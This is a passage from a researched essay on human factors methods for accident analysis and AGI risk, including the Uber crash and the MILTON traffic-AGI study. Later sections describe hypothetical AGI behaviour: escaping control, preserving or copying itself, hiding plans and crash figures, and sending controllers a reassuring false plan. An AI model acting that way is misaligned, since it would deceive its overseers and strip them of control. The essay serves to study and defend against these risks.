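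The stall warning is harder for them to explain as a system failure, because the system delivered it loudly and repeatedly. They call the failure a "misunderstood transaction", but they explain it by what the pilots may have believed. The aircraft had switched to a mode without its normal protection against stalling, and if the pilot flying hadn't realised this, he could have thought a stall was impossible. He may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. This explanation relies on individual psychology, as Plant and Stanton's explanation of Kegworth did.

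### The argument with Endsley

Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. She places these in a person's mind, so a researcher can measure them by stopping a simulated flight, blanking the screens, and checking the pilot's answers about altitude, speed and what comes next against the simulator. Stanton's group would instead map the information held by people and devices and ask whether each got what it needed in time. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* (2010), which Stanton co-wrote, traces the disagreement to different disciplines. Psychologists locate awareness in minds, engineers in displays and other objects, and systems researchers in the interaction between the two.

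Endsley replied to her critics in 2015, arguing that they had misunderstood her model. She also reviewed the rival accounts, including the distributed one. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed with her about the fallacies and strongly endorsed the concept. Stanton, Salmon and Walker answered in *Let the reader decide*, which called for a paradigm shift towards sociotechnical systems.

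Stanton, Salmon and Walker give their reasons more fully in a later review, *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*. They object to judging awareness by how closely it matches the objective situation. Experts tend to have a sparse mental picture, so a pilot who understands a situation well may hold fewer of its details in mind. People also act to change their situation, which an account of awareness as a picture of the world can miss. These are fair warnings about questioning pilots in a simulator. But Endsley's method at least produces answers that can be right or wrong, whereas the Air France networks don't measure how good anyone's awareness was.

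Salmon and colleagues also assume that systems, not individuals, hold situation awareness, so no crash could have contradicted their conclusion that the system lost awareness. Their findings about sidesticks and displays would be just as useful to someone who thinks only people can be aware.

The practical difference is smaller than they suggest. They write that a focus on individual cognition "inevitably leads" to remedies such as retraining and reprisals, but Endsley points out that research on situation awareness has guided the design of displays and automated systems as well as training. An investigator using her model could trace the crew's failure to understand the warning to the cockpit's confusing messages. The systems view does make it harder to look only at the pilot. In *Distributed situation awareness* (2022), Stanton's colleagues credit him with starting the shift to this view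 and say that the distributed model, controversial at first, has become more relevant as technology has changed.

### Eight analyses of one death

At about 21.58 on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. She died in hospital. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Police said that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone, which she contested, and that she had looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles. She looked up about half a second before the collision, when the car was travelling at 39 mph and was some nine metres from Herzberg.

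Vasquez worked eight-hour shifts, watching the road, checking the car's behaviour and making notes on a tablet. The car classified the obstacle as unknown, then as a car and then as a bicycle, and determined that emergency braking was needed, but nothing in the car warned the driver. Uber's engineers had disabled the Volvo's braking system because false alarms could make the ride erratic.

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues analysed the crash with eight methods to find one suitable for a proposed British road-collision investigation body. They worked from a preliminary official report and press coverage.

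| Method | What it brought out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap (links decisions across levels from equipment to government) | 39 decisions, actions and events, including the lack of testing standards | The thinking behind decisions; gradual drift towards danger |
| Bow-Tie (causes and consequences of one hazard) | Six threats and the defences that failed against them | Interactions between causes; regulation |
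| EAST Broken Nodes (networks of tasks, agents and information) | 22 of 61 nodes working badly | One of six system levels |
| Fault tree (conditions that combine to cause an event) | Disabled braking, late driver response and crossing place acting together | Interactions; continuous events |
| FRAM (variation in normal functions) | 7 of 13 functions outside what safety required | Government and regulators |
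| HFACS (categories of human and organisational failure) | Too many tasks for one driver; poor supervision | Government and regulators |
| STAMP–CAST (accidents as failures of control) | Weak controls at every level, including Volvo letting Uber disable its system | Environmental and complex organisational factors |
| STEP (a timeline) | The order of events up to the impact | Management and regulation |

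Stanton and colleagues preferred AcciMap, together with an Actor Map showing 19 people, organisations and things that could have influenced the crash. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) made the same recommendation to British policymakers. The comparison was not entirely neutral, because two of the four sets of criteria came from Jens Rasmussen, whose theory AcciMap is built on, and the researchers rated the methods' practicality themselves. But Stanton did not favour his own method, EAST. The more serious problem, which he had complained about for twenty years, is that most of the eight methods had little or no evidence of reliability or validity, and AcciMap's results depend heavily on who draws the map.

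The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published later in 2019, named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the main cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors, and both resemble entries on the AcciMap. It also found that Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The AcciMap includes the car's trouble classifying Herzberg, but not this reason for it.

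The criminal proceedings involved far fewer actors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

### Hindsight and responsibility

All these analyses started from a known disaster and worked backwards. In the Air France study, the "missing" information was whatever the investigators said the crew or cockpit should have had, so hindsight shaped the analysis from the start. The pilots had to pick out the important facts from many messages without knowing how the flight would end.

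The Uber study has a related weakness. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon describe the wider influences on the crash as "necessary for the collision to occur". But many test drives presumably ended safely despite the long shifts, the disabled emergency brakes and the absence of testing standards. Without comparing those drives with the crash, an analyst can't tell which of the 39 items made a crash more likely. Some items don't need that comparison. For example, working emergency brakes would plausibly have reduced the force of the impact, whatever else was wrong.

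Stanton can better answer the charge of hindsight in the case of partial automation, because he and Marsden warned about over-reliance twenty years before the Williston crash. Banks and colleagues applied that prediction to the crash.

The other complaint is that if 19 actors share a crash, nobody is responsible for it. Stanton and Salmon say their approach moves attention away from the driver and the pedestrian. This is reasonable for an investigator who wants to prevent the next crash, because punishing Vasquez would not re-enable the braking system in any car. But it doesn't settle whether she should have been watching the road. A company asked why it disabled a safety system can also use a long list of causes to deflect blame onto the regulator, the driver and the street lighting.

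"Designer error" has the opposite fault, since it blames another individual. Designers work under deadlines, commercial pressure and mistaken expectations too. If error is a symptom that needs explaining, as Banks and colleagues argue, then designers' errors need explaining as much as drivers' errors do.

Civil courts can divide the blame. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla blamed him. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, much as the safety board had said after the Williston crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company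 to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

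## How would human factors methods find and control the risks of AGI?

Stanton has written only briefly about AGI in his own name. *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Salmon et al., 2023) contains its ten authors' separate answers to three questions about AGI, and Stanton's answers are the best guide to his own views. Paul Salmon, professor of human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, led the paper.

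Stanton wrote that AGI could carry all the risks people have met with automation, "only more so". It might do its tasks less well than expected, as he and Marsden had warned about automated cars in 1996, or it might threaten humanity's future. He thought the danger would grow with the AGI's intelligence and its integration into connected systems, from little risk for a machine of low intelligence working alone to a potentially very great one for a superintelligence spread across many systems, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He suggested that the biggest threat might be a race between states to own the first dominant AGI.

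Stanton also thought that superintelligence might not be a problem in a single, unconnected machine. This is doubtful, because such a machine would still talk to people and might persuade them to connect it. A paper in a literature review he co-authored proposes defences against an AGI that manipulates its guards.

Stanton recommends handling AGI like any other risky change to a workplace. Developers should identify the risks and prepare contingency plans, introduce the change in small steps, monitor it, and roll it back if the risks are not under control. Human factors specialists should join the design early, because design choices have unintended results. This advice is sensible for a system that doesn't change or spread while people study it, but the same literature review reports an argument that developers will get only one chance, because an AGI that redesigns itself may make the original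 controls useless. Stanton doesn't explain how to roll back a system that can resist or has already copied itself elsewhere.

### How much time is there?

In 2023 Stanton, citing an expert assessment from 2011, said predictions for the arrival of AGI ranged from 50–100 years away to never. He thought AGI was probably some way off, which would give human factors time to influence its design. Forecasts are now much shorter, and some forecasters expect AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks within a few years. If they are even roughly right, the early design stage that Stanton wanted to influence is nearly over.

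Stanton told Leesman that fully driverless cars would need AGI, or "a brain at least as good as ours". He thought narrower AI might cope with motorways but not with towns, where children chase balls into the road. Waymo's driverless taxis are evidence against this, because they carry paying passengers through busy city streets and began doing so before anyone had built AGI as these papers define it. However, they only drive in areas the company has chosen, and staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. Stanton could still be right about a car that has to go anywhere a person can drive.

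### What earlier research had covered

The Australian project began without Stanton. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) took Prometheus, an imaginary AGI from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, and asked what human factors could do about it. They considered fifteen categories of method. Their conclusion that all of them could contribute, though some needed extending, doesn't help anyone choose between them.

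Stanton was fifth of six authors on the literature review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021). The reviewers searched three databases in August 2020 and found 136 records. After removing duplicates and applying their criteria, they kept 11 papers and added five from those papers' bibliographies. Of the final 16, eight were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of model, two assessed existing law or risk standards, and one was a survey. The reviewers sorted the risks into six categories.

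| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Escape from human control | Failed containment during development, or loss of control later |
| Unsafe goals | People set bad goals, or the AGI changes its goals as it improves itself |
| Unsafe development | A race to be first produces poor-quality AGI and political conflict |
| Poor ethics, morals and values | The AGI has the wrong morals or cannot reason morally |
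| Inadequate management | Existing law and risk management cannot cope |
| Existential risks | Threats to humanity as a whole |

The review left out conference papers, books, other reviews and anything on arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their work first. It therefore missed important work, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which set the terms of much of the debate, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which turned general worries about AI into problems that researchers could test on learning systems. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences. They defend peer review by saying that policymakers rely on it, but the exclusions partly explain their finding that few studies used formal methods.

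The group also found that only three of the 16 papers said what the AGI would be for. Most risk assessment methods start from a description of the tasks and goals, so an analyst can't apply them to "an AGI" in general. So the group invented particular AGIs and analysed those.

### Breaking the links in an imaginary road system

The most detailed example is MILTON, the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined it running the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. The government owns MILTON, whose goals are safety, efficiency, a healthy environment and a sound economy. It controls autonomous vehicles, road signs and surveillance, but people still drive some cars. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

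Stanton mainly contributed the method. He had developed EAST with colleagues, and in 2017 he and Harvey published EAST Broken Links, which uses EAST to predict risks. Six of the eight authors built the networks for MILTON in a two-day workshop, and Stanton and Chris Baber reviewed them.

EAST's task network connects jobs that depend on each other, such as monitoring the roads and operating them. The social network connects agents that communicate, which may be people, organisations or machines. The information network connects the facts the agents use, such as traffic status and road conditions. According to *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, researchers have used EAST in naval warfare, air traffic control, railway maintenance and the emergency services.

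Stanton had also modelled systems that did not yet exist. In 2016 he, Harris and Starr compared ways of crewing future airliners, including with a single pilot, by modelling each as a network of people and machines. Two years later, Banks, Stanton and two colleagues applied EAST to future roads.

In Broken Links, an analyst lists the information that should cross each link, supposes that one item fails to arrive, and writes down what could follow. Unlike SHERPA, the method doesn't start from a list of human errors, so the failure can be a machine's as easily as a person's.

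One link runs from MILTON to its human controllers. MILTON should send them its plans so that they can check these against what they programmed. If the plans don't arrive, the controllers don't know what MILTON intends and may fail to keep control of it. McLean and colleagues imagine that MILTON might try to get human drivers off the road by influencing insurers to raise premiums. Controllers who never saw that plan might learn of it only when drivers complained.

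Repeating this across the task and social networks gave 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between agents. Many belong to more than one category, so the category counts add up to more than 363.

| Risk to or from | Task links | Social links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | 0 | 26 | 26 |
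| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON removing itself from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON preserving itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The public relations risks were new to research on AGI. If MILTON does not explain its performance to the public, people may stop trusting it, and the government may have to remove it even if it runs the roads well. McLean and colleagues also found that missing information would often stop MILTON from learning. If it never receives detailed crash data, for instance, it can't recognise a new kind of crash.

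The method covers missing information better than false information. False airspeeds were the first faulty exchange in the Air France crash, and an AGI that wanted to avoid oversight could send its controllers a reassuring plan while following another, without breaking any link. McLean and colleagues discuss MILTON hiding bad crash figures and spreading misinformation, but breaking links one at a time doesn't prompt an analyst to look for lies.

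### Do the network figures add up?

The researchers also measured how closely connected each network was. Density is the number of links divided by the number possible:

density = links ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

Here n is the number of nodes, and each direction counts as a separate link. The task network has five tasks, which allow 5 × 4 = 20 links. It has 15 of these, so its density is 0.75. McLean and colleagues infer from this that if one task goes badly, the others will probably suffer.

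The social network is harder to make sense of. They say that it includes only links between MILTON and other agents. With 33 agents, that allows at most 64 links, one in each direction between MILTON and each of the other 32, but they report 546. That is about half of the 33 × 32 = 1,056 links possible among all the agents, which fits their stated density of 0.51. Their other figures also show links that don't involve MILTON. The police, for example, have outgoing links to 81 per cent of the other agents.

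They may have measured a full network and then broken only MILTON's links, since every example they give of a broken social link involves MILTON. In that case, the 222 social risks would still be valid. But if the network followed their stated rule, its density could not exceed 0.06, and they would have no basis for calling it highly connected. The discrepancy also affects their choice of personal apps, the police and social media as the key agents, because they based it on the same measurements.

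### A combat aircraft, and three kinds of control

Salmon led the group's other large study, of an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by AGI. Stanton is seventh of its eight authors. In the early version, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022), Salmon, McLean and colleagues mapped the system's purposes, values and functions, then broke nodes instead of links. They concluded that the worst risks came from an AGI pursuing its goals at the expense of other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, and that poor performance was less serious.

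In the full study, *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) added EAST Broken Links and found five categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Enfeeblement usually means that people lose abilities because machines do the work, a problem Bainbridge described in control rooms in 1983. Salmon's team thought existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks. But conventional safety management had never dealt with misaligned goals or superintelligence.

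That conclusion limits how much earlier work on automation can help. Bostrom and others had warned of both dangers long before, and the group's own review had listed unsafe goals and escape from control. Because the analysts knew what to look for, finding these risks again is weak evidence that the method would reveal a danger nobody had thought of. The public relations risks are a better argument for the method.

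The project sorts its remedies into three kinds, which UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* sets out on the university's website:

- **Controls on developers** would make sure that they build safe systems. Papers in the 2021 review proposed review boards for risky research and an international treaty.
- **Controls inside the AGI** include common sense, morals and rules for making decisions.
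- **Controls in the surrounding system** include regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and maintenance.

This is a useful correction to work that considers only the AI. In the Uber crash, for example, the company and the regulator failed as well as the car. Salmon later argued in *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* that every interaction in the system needs safety controls. But "morals" refers to an unsolved problem, and an engineer can't work out what to build from seeing it listed as a control.

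The MILTON study makes more specific suggestions. Developers could set minimum and maximum priorities for each goal, so that MILTON could not abandon safety to improve traffic flow. They could also design it to cope with missing data. Most ambitiously, McLean and colleagues want human controllers to have access to MILTON's "mind", including its simulations and plans. This follows from distributed situation awareness, because the controllers need to know what the AGI is aware of. McLean and colleagues call this a new direction for research and don't say how to do it. Both the MILTON and combat aircraft studies end by calling for more work on controls, so the group has so far made more progress in finding risks than in controlling them.

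### The alternative: STAMP and STPA

In STAMP, Nancy Leveson's model of accidents, safety is a problem of control. An analyst draws a hierarchy with governments and regulators near the top and the working system at the bottom. Controls pass down the hierarchy and feedback passes up. An accident happens when this structure fails to keep the system within safe limits as conditions change.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses such a hierarchy to look for hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages. The analyst first identifies the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The next three stages are to model who or what controls each process, work out how each control action could become unsafe, and develop scenarios in which that would happen. With MILTON, for example, an analyst might ask what would follow if the controllers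 ordered a shutdown too late. An analyst using Broken Links would ask only what would follow if some information did not reach the controllers.

The MILTON team drew on a STAMP model of Australian roads that Stanton co-authored, though he does not appear to have co-authored an STPA study of AGI. Gemma Read led the road study, *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (2023), which looked for gaps in how Australia controls new road technology. The researchers compared their model with existing ones for aviation, rail, construction and a military missile simulation. They found gaps including legislation and monitoring for behavioural adaptation by drivers.

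Other researchers have since applied STPA to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to help those responsible for AI systems find what could cause them to lose control of those systems. Its scenarios range from an AI rapidly copying itself out of its developer's reach to a gradual loss of human power. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) works through a hazard in which a model becomes more capable than its safeguards allow for. The system must then detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model, which an engineer can turn into a requirement more easily than they could a list of 363 risks.

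### Doubts, including the authors' own

No one outside the team checked the MILTON networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues acknowledge this but say that they know the methods and the roads well, and that no experts on such a system exist because nobody is building one. But experts on its parts do exist. Ten outside specialists in road safety and related fields had reviewed the STAMP model in a two-hour workshop, and AI researchers could have judged whether MILTON's behaviour was plausible.

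The researchers also counted the risks without ranking them. A bus company that lacks cost data and an AGI that conceals its plans each count as one risk. In SHERPA, the analyst at least rates each error's probability and criticality. The totals also depend on how finely the analysts divided the information. If they had listed crashes and injuries separately, the number of safety risks would probably have risen without any change in the actual danger on the roads. The totals of 183 safety risks and 21 loss-of-control risks therefore don't show which deserves more attention.

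Scott McLean, who led the MILTON study, pointed out in his own answers for Salmon et al. that most human factors methods are slow to apply and produce a static picture, while an AGI may learn and change quickly. He wanted to combine these methods with computer simulations that can be run many times. He also doubted that hierarchical methods such as STAMP would suit future systems, which may work more like networks.

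Several of his co-authors had more basic doubts. Nancy Cooke rejected the premise that AGI is possible and thought trying to build it was a waste of time. Missy Cummings worried more about people who believe it already exists and trust ordinary AI too much, such as drivers who climb into the back seat of a Tesla. Baber argued that aligning an AGI's values with human ones could not remove the risk, because human values can't be reduced to quantities for a machine to maximise. The paper overstates the agreement when it reports a "clear consensus" that AGI could pose a significant threat, since Cooke thought its risks would be no different from those of guns, planes or social media.

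Peter Hancock, who co-wrote the project's first paper, expected human factors to have little influence, because companies adopt it when it helps profits and drop it when it doesn't. Salmon was more hopeful, but he felt that people in AI safety did not fully understand what his field could do. The recent STPA papers suggest that people in AI safety are becoming more interested in safety engineering methods, though they have taken up Leveson's method rather than Stanton's.
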